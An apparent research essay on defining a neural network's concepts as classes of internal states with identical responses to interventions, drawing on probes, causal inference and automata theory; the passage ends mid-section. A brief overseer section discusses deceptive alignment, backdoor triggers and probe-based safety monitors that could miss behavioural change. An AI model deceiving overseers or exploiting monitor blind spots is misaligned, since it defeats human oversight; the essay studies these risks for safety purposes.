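# Identifying learned concepts in neural networks by the effects of interventions on their internal states

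## Networks, internal states and interventions

Interpretability is the part of machine learning research that tries to work out what a trained neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. Much of this research concerns concepts, which are distinctions between situations that the network learned in training, such as whether a sentence is true or whether a door in a simulated room is locked. Developers choose the training procedure but don't write these distinctions in by hand, so the distinctions are unlabelled. One way to find them is to make the same intervention from many different internal states of the network, record the results, and group the states that lead to the same results.

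### Internal states and probes

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by weights set during training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. An internal state is the vector of all activations at a chosen layer and moment. The subject network is the network whose concepts the researcher wants to identify, as opposed to any auxiliary model used to study it.

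The most common tool for reading an internal state is the probe, a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen property from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the linear form as $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the internal state, $W$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to labelled examples, and $g$ turns the raw score into a prediction. To test a language model for sentiment, for example, researchers record its internal states at one layer on a few thousand sentences, label each sentence positive or negative, fit the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. If the probe does well, sentiment is decodable from that layer. A flexible probe can also do well by memorising, so careful researchers train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and report how much better the first one does.

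Information that can be decoded from an internal state may be left over from earlier processing and never used by later layers. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found an example in a vision network that they had tuned to count black shapes on a grid. The network keeps a vector of 768 numbers for each patch of the image, plus one extra vector, the CLS token, which gathers information about the whole image. In the middle layers, a linear probe could read the count from the CLS token about 90 per cent of the time. Huang and Chang then ran the network on an image with two shapes and on a copy with one shape removed, and transplanted the CLS token from the first run into the second. If the network had been relying on that token, its answer should have changed from 1 to 2. The answer stayed at 1 when they transplanted the token in the middle layers, and changed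 to 2 only when they did so in the final layers.

The opposite mismatch also occurred in those middle layers. Probes recovered the count poorly from the patches that contained a shape, yet transplanting a single such patch changed the answer. A researcher relying only on probes would have chosen the wrong patches in both cases. These results come from one small network on toy images, and the failed transplants are weaker evidence than the successful ones. As Barez and colleagues warn about tests of this kind, a network may hold the same information in two places, in which case disturbing one of them changes nothing.

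In a language model, too, the features that line up with a probe can differ from those that affect the model's answers. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model that they had instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They split the model's activations into thousands of component directions, or features, and ranked these twice, once by how closely each lines up with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to it. Only twelve features were in the top hundred of both lists. Deleting features from this overlap flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the model's answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features on the probe list alone flipped about 6 per cent, and deleting random features flipped 1 per cent. The difference between overlapping and probe-only features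 shrank to roughly 12 against 8.5 per cent when the features were chosen on one half of the data and tested on the other, so its size looks less secure than the ordering. Further training can also weaken the effect of information that remains decodable. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, fine-tuned a small model until its decisions responded to a piece of information only 15 per cent as strongly as before, while the information remained 98 per cent as decodable.

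### Observing and intervening

The transplants and deletions are interventions. Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it and leaving the rest of the system alone. Probability theory needs separate notation for this. $P(y \mid do(a))$ is the probability of the outcome $y$ when somebody makes $a$ happen, whereas $P(y \mid a)$ is the probability of $y$ among the cases where $a$ is observed.

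The two can differ greatly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of Cheryl, who has a potassium deficiency on one day in five without knowing it. On those days she eats a banana on the way to work with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days both probabilities are 0.1. The bananas have no effect on her migraines. Over a hundred days, she eats a banana on about 26, 18 of them deficiency days, and gets a migraine on about 17 of those 26. So $P(\text{migraine} \mid \text{banana})$ is about 0.65, against 0.12 on days without a banana, and someone who tracked only bananas and migraines would wrongly advise her to stop eating bananas.

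Now suppose that a friend hands her a banana every morning. She still has the deficiency on 20 days in 100, so she gets $20 \times 0.9 + 80 \times 0.1 = 26$ migraines. $P(\text{migraine} \mid do(\text{banana}))$ is therefore 0.26, and the probability is also 0.26 if the friend takes her bananas away. She could use the diary to predict migraines, but not to decide what to eat, because the deficiency causes both the eating and the migraines and the diary doesn't record it. Statisticians call this confounding. A randomised trial avoids it by assigning the treatment by coin toss, so that nothing else affects who receives it.

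Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the example of refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request, to explain what probes and interventions can show. A probe can establish that $p(y \mid h)$ differs from $p(y)$, meaning that the internal state $h$ predicts refusal, $y$. Probe accuracy doesn't establish whether replacing $h$ with another state $\tilde{h}$ would change the refusal, which depends on $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$, because some earlier layer might be driving both $h$ and the refusal. They also limit what can be concluded from interventions. If overwriting a state produces a refusal, that shows an effect under the conditions tested, but not that one has found *the* mechanism of refusal or that the effect will survive a new kind of attack.

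In these examples the researcher changes an activation inside the network. An intervention can also set something outside the network, such as a word in the prompt or a game-playing program's next move. The researcher can then leave the internal state as it is and ask what follows from it under each action.

### Grouping by what things do

This section also uses equivalence relations, which sort a collection into classes. For example, two keys in a caretaker's box can be counted as equivalent if they open exactly the same doors in a building with five doors. Every key is equivalent to itself. If one key is equivalent to another, the other is equivalent to it. If a first key is equivalent to a second and the second to a third, the first is equivalent to the third. Any relation with these three properties is an equivalence relation, and it always divides the collection into classes so that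 each item is in exactly one. The set of classes is called a partition, or quotient.

Many ordinary similarities fail the last condition. One example is being within a millimetre of the same length. A chain of keys, each within a millimetre of the next, can run from the shortest in the box to the longest, with no natural place to divide the keys into groups.

The caretaker has to find the classes by trying the keys in the locks, because a brass key and a steel one may be in the same class, and two keys that look identical may not be. The classes also depend on the doors. If the owner adds a sixth door, a class may split into keys that open it and keys that don't, but two separate classes can never merge.

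*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) compares two ways of grouping images by the probability of a viewer's behaviour. In its running example, a hidden coin toss decides whether an image contains a vertical bar, and the same toss makes the behaviour more likely by a route that bypasses the image. A second toss decides whether the image contains a horizontal bar, and seeing that bar makes the behaviour more likely. Both bars predict the behaviour equally well. If images are grouped by the probability of the behaviour given the image as found, the vertical bar affects the grouping. If they are grouped by the probability of the behaviour after someone has altered the pixels to produce the image, there are only two classes, images with a horizontal bar and images without one, because painting in a vertical bar doesn't change the hidden toss.

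### No list of concepts, and no fixed coordinates

A researcher studying a trained network starts without a sensible set of candidate concepts. The network's visible parts are a poor guide, because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with attention heads, the units that move information between positions in a text. Probes can't supply the candidates, because someone must first think of a concept and collect labelled examples of it. The paper mentions a small network that had learned addition modulo a fixed number, as on a clock face. The network used a version of the Fourier transform, which researchers discovered only by analysing its internal workings. Probing for carried digits, the obvious candidate, would not have revealed this method.

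A further difficulty is that two networks can give the same output on every input but represent a quantity differently. Suppose that one network has a layer of two neurons with activations $h_1$ and $h_2$, and that its next layer adds them. In a second network, the two neurons hold $h_1 + h_2$ and $h_1 - h_2$, and the next layer outputs the first value and ignores the second. If $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 1$, the second network's neurons hold 4 and 2, and both networks output 4. The sum is spread over two neurons in the first network but held by a single neuron in the second, so a search for a "sum neuron" would succeed only in the second.

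*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) gives the general form. If the next layer computes $y = Wh$, then for any invertible matrix $D$ one can replace the state by $\tilde{h} = Dh$ and the weights by $\tilde{W} = WD^{-1}$. The output is unchanged, because $\tilde{W}\tilde{h} = WD^{-1}Dh = Wh$, but the distances between states can change. If $D$ stretches one direction a hundredfold, two states that were close together can end up far apart. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) concludes that any method based on distances between activations partly measures an arbitrary choice of weights. This includes clustering internal states by closeness, the natural first attempt at finding concepts.

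How much freedom a real network leaves is less clear-cut. The cancellation is exact in a plain layered network, but *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) points out that in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, the rescaling of activations can make it only approximate. Li and colleagues count rotations as the only exact freedom left in their transformers, but a rotation is enough to change which neuron carries what. The freedom is also limited at the final layer. According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), if two models give identical output scores on all inputs, then under mild conditions their final-layer states differ by no more than a linear map and a shift.

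Ideally, a criterion for concepts would give the same answer in any coordinates. The essay *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory* discusses what such a criterion could refer to if every reversible relabelling is allowed, not only the linear ones. For a function on a finite set, it could refer to how the function groups inputs that share an output. Suppose a function sends three of five inputs to one output and the remaining two to another. However the inputs and outputs are renamed, the function still groups the inputs three and two, so no renaming can turn it into one that groups them four and one.

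The proposal is to group the subject network's internal states and treat each group as one of the network's concepts. Two states belong to the same group if every available intervention has the same effects when applied to either one.

Renaming the states doesn't change the effects of interventions, so it can't change the classes. But the classes do depend on which interventions are available. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

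In the discussion under *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory*, one reader objects that coordinates are not this arbitrary, because common activation functions act on each neuron separately and so single out the neurons as a natural set of axes. The essay itself concedes that full coordinate freedom rules out any appeal to sparsity, the tendency for only a few components to matter much on a given input, because one can always choose coordinates in which a layer looks sparse. A criterion based on effects alone therefore cannot use sparsity to help identify concepts.

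### What overseers would use it for

People who oversee AI systems mostly judge them by their behaviour, but a system that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere. Barez and colleagues count deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to have adopted the aims of its training, among the failures that behavioural safety measures do not reliably catch. This is a reason to examine a model's internal states, and companies have begun to do so. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on monitoring for Google's models, describes how probes went from diagnostic tools to active safety monitors used to detect high-stakes requests or signs of deceptive intent. If such a monitor reads a feature that the model does not use, the model's behaviour can change while the reading stays the same.

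A probe used only for detection may not need to read a direction that the model itself uses. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment on a model with a hidden trigger that switches on harmful behaviour. Given one triggered input and one ordinary one, a simple linear probe would rank the triggered one higher more than 99 per cent of the time. The case for a criterion based on effects is stronger for other purposes that Sharkey and colleagues list, such as predicting what a model will do in untested situations or deliberately altering one of its mechanisms. Both depend on what would happen if something were different, and a correlation in past data may not hold then.

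A more practical reason to define concepts by their effects is that networks change during training. The same network may store its information along different axes at two points in its training, and Barez and colleagues note that a probe fitted at one point performs worse when applied at the other. An overseer who defines concepts as directions in activation space therefore has to find them again after each update. Defining them by their effects wouldn't remove that work, but it would give the overseer a fixed description of what to look for.

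## Concepts as classes of states with the same effects

Grouping internal states by what follows from them needs an exact statement, because small differences in wording lead to different groups. Let $h$ and $h'$ be two internal states of the subject network. Let $I$ be the intervention set, the list of interventions that somebody is able to carry out, and let $y$ stand for any outcome that somebody is able to record afterwards. The two states are interventionally equivalent, written $h \sim_I h'$, when

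$$P(y \mid do(i), h) = P(y \mid do(i), h') \quad \text{for every intervention } i \text{ in } I \text{ and every outcome } y.$$

Each side is the probability of $y$ when a researcher observes the network in the given state and then performs intervention $i$. A state's response signature is the list of its outcome distributions, one for each intervention in the set, so two states are equivalent exactly when their signatures are identical. All states with the same signature form an interventional class, and under the proposal, each class is one of the network's concepts.

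### What follows from the definition

Having the same signature is an equivalence relation, just as opening the same doors was for the caretaker's keys, so the classes form a partition.

Suppose a new instrument lets the researcher expand the intervention set from $I$ to a larger set $J$. If two states respond alike to everything in $J$, they also respond alike to everything in $I$, because $J$ contains all of $I$. Old classes may therefore split but never merge. The same is true when the researcher records outcomes in more detail. For example, recording how far an object moves, rather than only whether it moves, may split some classes but can't merge any. An observer who can make few interventions or distinguish few outcomes finds fewer classes.

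The partition is also the coarsest one that preserves all the tested responses. To prove this, take any other way of labelling the states, $\phi(h)$, that is good enough to predict every response without looking at the state itself. In symbols, there is some function $f$ with

$$P(y \mid do(i), h) = f(\phi(h), i, y).$$

If two states have the same label, the right-hand side is the same for both, so their signatures agree and they belong to the same interventional class. Each group in the rival labelling therefore fits inside one interventional class. The rival labelling may divide the states more finely than necessary, but it can't have fewer groups than there are interventional classes. A labelling that merges two interventional classes gives the wrong probability for at least one intervention, because the two signatures differ.

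### A worked example

Suppose that a robot stands in front of a box that is red or blue, light or heavy, and magnetic or not, which makes eight kinds of box, and that the robot's network registers all three properties in its internal state. The robot has three actions. Looking reveals the colour. Pushing moves a light box with probability 0.9 and a heavy one with probability 0.2. Holding out a magnet reveals whether the box sticks to it. The eight response signatures are as follows.

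| Box | Look: probability of seeing red | Push: probability that it moves | Magnet: probability that it sticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, light, magnetic | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Red, light, non-magnetic | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Red, heavy, magnetic | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Red, heavy, non-magnetic | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Blue, light, magnetic | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Blue, light, non-magnetic | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Blue, heavy, magnetic | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
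| Blue, heavy, non-magnetic | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

If the robot can only look, only the first column of numbers matters, and the eight rows fall into two classes of four. If it can look and push, there are four classes of two. If it can also use the magnet, every row is different, so there are eight classes. If it can only push, there are again two classes, but they separate light boxes from heavy ones regardless of colour.

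States that differ only in an irrelevant detail belong to the same class. Suppose the network also registers the brightness of the room on a scale of 100 levels, and the room is never too dark to see the colour. The network now has 800 internal states but still eight classes, each with 100 states. Weight would also be irrelevant if light and heavy boxes moved equally often when pushed and weight didn't affect the outcome of any other action.

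The definition concerns probabilities, so one push isn't enough to identify a state's class. A push moves a light box with probability $0.9$ and a heavy box with probability $0.2$. If light and heavy boxes are equally common, a box that has just moved is light with probability $0.9/(0.9 + 0.2)$, or about 0.82.

The classes also needn't match ordinary words. With all three actions available, heavy boxes are spread over four classes, so no single class corresponds to "heavy". A researcher who wants "heavy" on its own can compute a separate partition for each action. In this example, that gives three two-way divisions, by colour, weight and magnetism, and the eight classes are their overlaps. Each division matches a single property only because the result of each action depends on a single property.

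### Kinds of intervention and kinds of effect

In the box example, the robot acted on the world and the effect was an event in the world. Researchers can also give the network a later input or task, or edit its activations directly, and they can record the network's outputs as the effect. The choice of action and effect can change how the same internal states are grouped into classes.

When someone outside the network decides that the robot will push, the network cannot influence whether the box moves. Its internal state is then only evidence of what the box is like. Classes based on events in the world therefore show what information a state carries, but like probes, they do not show whether the network uses it.

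Now suppose the robot's job is to put red boxes on the left and blue ones on the right, and the researcher records the commands it sends to its arm. With no further input, the eight kinds of box lead to two kinds of command, so there are two classes. If the researcher adds a later task, such as lifting the box, the network may command a firmer grip for heavy boxes, which makes four classes. If magnetism was never useful in training, the commands may not depend on it in any later task, and the count then stays at four, whereas the tests on the box itself gave eight. States can also differ in their outputs but not in anything that will happen to the box, as when a network moves the arm more slowly in dim light.

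*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) defines separate equivalence relations for what the environment does in response to actions, what the agent does in response to observations, and what the two do together. These relations group histories (records of past actions and observations), whereas the proposal groups internal states, but the same distinction applies to both. In the paper's example, the environment has a hidden switch with two positions. One action resets the switch by a coin toss and the other leaves it alone. After either action, the agent gets a reading of the switch's position that is wrong with a fixed probability.

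If this probability is 0.2, an agent that has just reset the switch and read 1 should be 80 per cent sure that the switch is at 1. If it leaves the switch alone and reads 1 again, it should be 94 per cent sure, and after a third such reading, 98 per cent. Each of these histories gives a different forecast for the next reading, so an agent that can leave the switch alone indefinitely produces infinitely many classes. Baltieri and colleagues connect the environment to a simple controller that never leaves the switch alone more than twice before resetting it. Grouping histories by what the controller will do gives finitely many classes, and grouping them by everything that happens once controller and environment are connected gives five. The infinite collection also shrinks to five if histories are compared only under actions that the controller would take, with one extra class for requests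 that it would never carry out.

Editing activations can reveal differences between states that no later input can reveal. Suppose a network has two neurons that respond to heaviness, and it commands a firm grip if either is active. Both neurons are active in state A, but only the first is active in state B. If the states are otherwise identical and no later step treats the neurons differently, any later input leads to the same outputs from both states. But if a researcher switches off the first neuron, the grip stays firm in state A and becomes loose in state B.

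In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) came to a similar conclusion about their own earlier definition, which treated two states of a system as equivalent when every possible sequence of later inputs led to the same outputs. Under that definition, a recurrent network, which feeds its own activations back into itself, has the same classes of states as an enormous lookup table that gives the same answers. Kanai and Ma think the difference between the two may matter for consciousness, so they add interventions on a system's internal parts and measurements of those parts. They leave it to each theory of consciousness to specify which internal interventions to allow. A researcher looking for concepts has to make the same choice without such a theory.

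Edits to activations make the classes depend on the choice of coordinates again, a dependence the definition seemed to remove. The two networks described earlier compute the same sum, but one has neurons holding $h_1$ and $h_2$ and the other has neurons holding $h_1 + h_2$ and $h_1 - h_2$. Both output 4 in the situations $(h_1, h_2) = (3, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$. If the researcher sets the first neuron to zero, the first network outputs 1 in the first situation and 2 in the second, so its two states belong to different classes. The second network outputs 0 in both, so its two states remain in the same class. The classes agree only if the researcher translates the edit into the second network's coordinates, where it becomes a more complicated operation than setting one neuron to zero.

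Replacing the whole internal state with a fixed vector cannot separate states, because it erases whatever distinguished them and every starting state then leads to the same result. Only edits that keep part of the original state can split a class.

The network's outputs on later inputs seem like the most useful effect to record for an overseer who wants to predict its behaviour. Someone who wants to use the network to learn about the world has more reason to test against the world. In both cases, a reported set of concepts means little unless the report also states which interventions and outcomes were used to find them.

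### Which actions count as interventions

Even with a list of interventions, people can disagree about whether someone has carried one out. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this with a dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, and Sofia is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if Omar intervenes to set B to 5, the distribution of A will not change. Omar tries something that sets B to 5 but also fixes A at 1, and Sofia objects that he has intervened on A as well. He then tries something else that sets B to 5 and leaves the distribution of A unchanged, and Sofia takes this as confirmation that she was right.

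Her prediction that A won't change is true by definition, because she counts an action as "setting B" only if it leaves A unchanged. The prediction would be equally true if B caused A. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action counts as a given intervention exactly when its results match what the model predicts for that intervention, then no experiment can refute a causal model that fits the passively observed data.

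It is hard to avoid this circle by setting reasonable-looking rules. Jørgensen and colleagues consider four of them:

- An action whose results match an intervention in the model counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- How one reads an action doesn't depend on which other interventions are on the list.
- An action that creates new dependencies between the variables doesn't count as an intervention.

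They prove that, for any action that changes the distribution of the measured quantities, only the circular reading satisfies all four rules. Any non-circular reading must therefore break at least one of them. One of their alternatives drops the first rule and admits only interventions that cut a variable off completely from its usual causes. Experiments can then refute a model, though a model may fail merely because the available actions are messier than the reading allows.

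The definition of interventional equivalence is less vulnerable to this problem than a causal model, because it needs only a distribution of outcomes for each action, not a diagram of which variable causes which. Jørgensen and colleagues also start from such distributions. But the problem returns if the researcher decides after seeing the outcomes which actions were genuine. Suppose a researcher discards every trial in which the box stayed put, on the grounds that it can't have been a proper push. Light and heavy boxes then both move with probability 1, and the classes no longer distinguish boxes by weight. The researcher can avoid this by defining the push in terms of the movement and force of the robot's arm before the trials begin. If some pushes are gentle and others hard, the measured probability is an average over them, and the classes may depend on the proportion of each.

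Edits to activations are easy to specify in this sense. "Add this vector at layer 12" describes one specific operation, whereas "Make the network believe that the box is heavy" is an interpretation of that operation. Anyone who counts the edit as successful only when the network then acts as if the box were heavy can make Sofia's mistake.

### Why near-equality doesn't give classes

Nobody can observe whether two probabilities are exactly equal. If a heavy box has a 20% chance of moving when pushed, a hundred pushes will move it about 20 times, but 15 or 26 wouldn't be surprising. The obvious remedy is to allow a tolerance and count two states as equivalent if their probabilities differ by no more than, say, 0.1.

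Near-equality of effects is not an equivalence relation, because it is not transitive. For example, a push might move the box with probability 0.50 from one state, 0.58 from a second and 0.66 from a third. If states match when their probabilities differ by 0.08 but not when they differ by 0.16, the second state matches both of the others, but the first and third don't match each other.

Every way of forcing the states into classes has a drawback. The researcher could group all linked states together, which puts these three in one class, but a long enough chain of small steps would then put states with probabilities of 0 and 1 in the same class. Fixed boundaries, for example at every multiple of 0.1, give a true partition but separate 0.599 from 0.601. The researcher could also require that no two members of a class differ by more than 0.1, but then 0.58 could go with either 0.50 or 0.66,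 and the definition doesn't determine which.

How much this matters depends on the network and its task. In the box example, the only probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, so any tolerance smaller than 0.7 recovers the right classes once the estimates are good enough. If the robot had met boxes of every weight from one kilogram to fifty, the probabilities would probably form a continuum, and any list of weight classes would depend on where the researcher drew the boundaries. Brodu and Crutchfield (2021), in *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines*, accept that finite data can yield only an approximate set of classes. Their method places the classes in a space with a natural measure of distance between outcome distributions, so a continuum of classes can be studied without dividing it into discrete groups. Researchers who applied this approach to networks would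 still use the signatures but would no longer require a short list of discrete concepts.

### Where the idea comes from

Defining a state by its consequences is an old idea in automata theory. An automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a finite number of internal states, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the central theorem in 1957, and Nerode published his version in *Linear automaton transformations* (Nerode, 1958). For a given set of strings, two strings are equivalent if adding the same symbols to the end of both always produces either two strings in the set or two strings outside it. A finite automaton can recognise the set exactly when this relation has finitely many classes, and the smallest such automaton has one state for each class.

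For example, suppose the acceptable strings are those with an even number of 1s. Any two strings with an even number of 1s are equivalent, as are any two with an odd number, so there are two classes and an automaton with two states is enough. Now suppose the acceptable strings consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Completing the string takes one b after "a" and two after "aa", so runs of a's of different lengths are never equivalent. There are therefore infinitely many classes, and no finite automaton can recognize these strings. In a network, the continuation corresponds to the intervention and acceptance to the outcome.

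#### Causal states

James Crutchfield and Karl Young extended the idea to random processes. According to the survey *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, they based their first claims on Nerode's construction. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) give the mature version in *Computational Mechanics*. Two pasts of a process are equivalent if they lead to the same probability distribution over all futures, and the classes of equivalent pasts are called causal states. For example, suppose a process emits 0s and 1s, never emits two 0s in a row, and tosses a fair coin after every 1 to choose the next symbol. The probabilities of its futures depend only on whether the last symbol was a 0 or a 1, so it has two causal states.

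Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the causal states predict the future as well as the complete past, and that any other partition of pasts that predicts equally well must subdivide the causal states, apart from exceptions with probability zero. The coarsest-partition argument above gives the same result, with responses in place of futures. They also describe building the partition in stages, comparing pasts by their predictions for the next symbol, then for the next two, then three, where each stage can only split the classes from the stage before.

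Despite the name, this construction involves no interventions. In *Reconstruction of Epsilon-Machines in Predictive Frameworks and Decisional States*, Brodu (2011) warns that prediction differs from causation. Sneezing and coughing are good predictors of illness, but they are symptoms of it.

#### Adding actions

Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001) added actions in *Predictive Representations of State*, which builds on Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire's work on deterministic systems and Herbert Jaeger's work on random processes without actions. They define a test as a sequence of actions together with a sequence of observations. The prediction for a test is the probability of getting those observations if one takes those actions. They represent a system's state as a list of such predictions, chosen so that the list determines the prediction for every other test.

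In their example, a system has five positions in a row. The "float" action moves it one step left or right at random, but a step that would take it off either end leaves it in place. The "reset" action sends it to the far right, and the observer sees a 1 only if the system was already there. If the system starts at the far right, a reset gives a 1 with probability 1 after no floats, 0.5 after one or two floats, and 0.375 after three. A researcher who could only test the system by resetting it would therefore put the histories with one float and two floats in the same class. Adding the longer test "float, then reset" splits this class, because that test gives a 1 with probability 0.5 after one float and 0.375 after two.

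The example also shows that a short description may cover infinitely many classes. The probability of seeing a 1 keeps falling towards 0.2 as floats accumulate but never reaches it, so each number of floats gives a different class. Yet the predictions for two tests, "reset" and "float, then reset", determine all the others, although the rule for updating them is not linear. Littman and colleagues prove that the linear version of their scheme needs no more tests than the smallest conventional model of the system has hidden states.

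Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, extended causal states to systems that receive inputs. Two histories of inputs and outputs are equivalent if they give the same distribution over future outputs for every sequence of future inputs. Barnett and Crutchfield explain that the definition must specify the future inputs because otherwise the classes would depend on where the inputs came from.

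One of their examples shows how an observer can miss classes without this step. A device receives a stream of 0s and 1s and alternates between copying a symbol and flipping it. There are two classes, because the device will flip the next symbol if its last output matched its last input, and copy it otherwise. Suppose the inputs are fair coin tosses and an observer predicts only the outputs. A flipped coin toss is as random as a copied one, so both classes lead to the same forecast and the observer finds only one. The observer can distinguish the two classes by asking what the device would do with a particular input.

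#### Separating causes from correlates

Unlike the work above, Chalupka and colleagues' study of images and viewers' behaviour allowed for confounding. Their observational partition groups images by the behaviour that follows when one finds an image, and their causal partition groups them by the behaviour that follows when one makes the image. Experiments are expensive, so they asked how much the observational partition reveals about the causal one. According to their causal coarsening theorem, for almost all of the processes that could have produced a given observational partition, the causal partition is a coarsening of it. Images in the same observational class then also have the same causal effect, so the experimenter needs to test only one image from each class. For black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, four experiments could be enough to cover about $10^{30}$ possible images.

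"Almost all" allows exceptions, and the example of the horizontal and vertical bars can be modified to give one. Suppose the behaviour has probability 0.1 when neither the horizontal bar nor the hidden coin toss favours it, 0.5 when one does, and 0.9 when both do. Among images as found, the behaviour has probability 0.5 whether an image has only a vertical bar or only a horizontal one, so both kinds are in the same observational class. If an experimenter paints the images instead, the hidden toss is favourable half the time for each kind, so the probability is 0.3 with only the vertical bar and 0.7 with only the horizontal one. The two kinds therefore belong to different causal classes, and an experimenter who tested one and assumed the same result for the other would be wrong.

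The tie is a coincidence that a slight change to one of the numbers would break. Chalupka and colleagues compare their theorem to the faithfulness assumption in causal inference, which rules out such coincidences. With limited data, though, a difference between 0.50 and 0.51 may be hard to tell from an exact tie, so the practical risk is greater than "almost all" suggests. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) extends the theorem to the grouping of effects as well as causes.

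Chalupka and colleagues define their causal partition by setting the image itself, whereas interventional equivalence has the researcher observe the network's internal state and set something else. This difference may not matter for the network's outputs. If $h$ contains everything from the past that later steps of the computation use, the outputs don't depend on whether the network arrived at $h$ by itself or a researcher set it. The difference matters a great deal for events in the world, because changing a network's record of a box's weight doesn't change the weight of the box.

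#### The 2026 restatement

The closest match to the definition for networks comes from Churilov (2026), in *Predictive Holonomy and Minimal Completion of Coarse Dynamics*. He considers a process in which somebody takes actions and receives observations, and writes the condition with the *do* notation. Two histories $x$ and $x'$ are equivalent when

$$P(\mathbf{o} \mid x, do(\mathbf{a})) = P(\mathbf{o} \mid x', do(\mathbf{a}))$$

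for every finite sequence of future actions $\mathbf{a}$ and every compatible sequence of observations $\mathbf{o}$. He calls this counterfactual predictive equivalence. The notation makes it explicit that somebody sets the future actions, so these probabilities can differ from the frequencies in a log of past behaviour.

Churilov proves that the class of a history is enough to predict the results of any finite sequence of actions, that the class together with the next action and observation determines the next class, and that no exact representation can be coarser. In the one-paragraph proof, sufficiency follows directly from the definition, and minimality follows from the argument given above for the rival labelling $\phi$. Most of the paper is about a different problem, the memory that a simplified description of a system needs to evolve by itself. Churilov presents the theorem as an extension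 of causal states and their input-output version. The theorem's merit is that it combines actions, interventions and minimality in one short statement.

To apply the theorem to a network, we treat the internal state as a summary of the history, $h = \phi(x)$. If this summary determines all the probabilities, then by minimality there is a function $g$ that maps the internal state to the history's class. Histories with different consequences therefore never share an internal state, and grouping the internal states by their signatures gives the same classes as grouping the histories.

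Trained networks rarely summarise their histories that well. Suppose the robot once lifted the box and so had evidence of its weight, but its network has since lost that information. Some histories with light boxes and some with heavy ones now lead to the same internal state. If light and heavy boxes are equally common, a push from that state moves the box with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$, although no box in the room moves with that probability. If nine boxes in ten are heavy, the probability is 0.27. The class of such a state depends on what information the network has kept and on which boxes the robot usually encounters.

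## How this definition differs from other accounts of concepts

Interpretability researchers also use the word "concept" for properties that a probe can read, directions in activation space, variables of an algorithm that a network carries out, and hidden causes that any good model of the world would have to include. These all agree with the interventional classes in easy cases, but not in others.

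### Four rival accounts

Researchers who work with probes define a concept as a property that a small model can predict from the internal state. For example, a probe could predict the room's brightness from the robot's internal states, even though brightness didn't divide any classes.

The classes can also depend on a property that a linear probe misses. Suppose that a lamp lights when exactly one of two switches is up, and that a network that receives the switch positions as input has one neuron for each switch, with activation 1 for up and 0 for down. If the only test is to turn on the power, the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) form one class and (0, 0) and (1, 1) form the other. A linear probe gives each state a score and compares it with a threshold. The scores of the first two states add up to the same total as the scores of the other two, so the probe can't put one pair above the threshold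 and the other below. A more flexible probe could separate the pairs, given suitable labels.

Other researchers identify a concept with a direction in activation space and measure how strongly the concept is present by how far a state lies along it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table". One can look for a direction that separates plural subjects from singular ones, or for a vector that makes "are" more likely relative to "is" when added to the state. To find directions without labels, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a model that learns many directions and rebuilds each activation vector from only a few of them.

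The stock has to be large because networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions, using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. In Levine's illustration, five features share a plane, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. If two neighbouring features are active at strength 1, a reading along one of them gives $1 + \cos 72°$, or about 1.31, instead of 1. The network can tolerate such errors as long as few features are active at once.

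Levine asks whether a sparse autoencoder finds features that the network uses, or only coordinates in which the activations are easier to describe. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction, which can require distinctions that don't affect any outcome. Suppose the robot's network stores a box's weight along one direction, and a push moves every box under 20 kilograms and none above. The autoencoder must distinguish 25 kilograms from 40 to reconstruct the activations, but if pushing is the only action, both weights belong to the same class. A steering vector is closer to the interventional account because researchers test it by its effects. But it specifies a change to a state, whereas a class is a set of states that respond alike.

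#### Variables in an algorithm

In causal abstraction, a concept is a variable in a simple algorithm, matched to a part of the network that has the same causal role. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task in which a network takes two pairs of shapes as input. The right answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False otherwise. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

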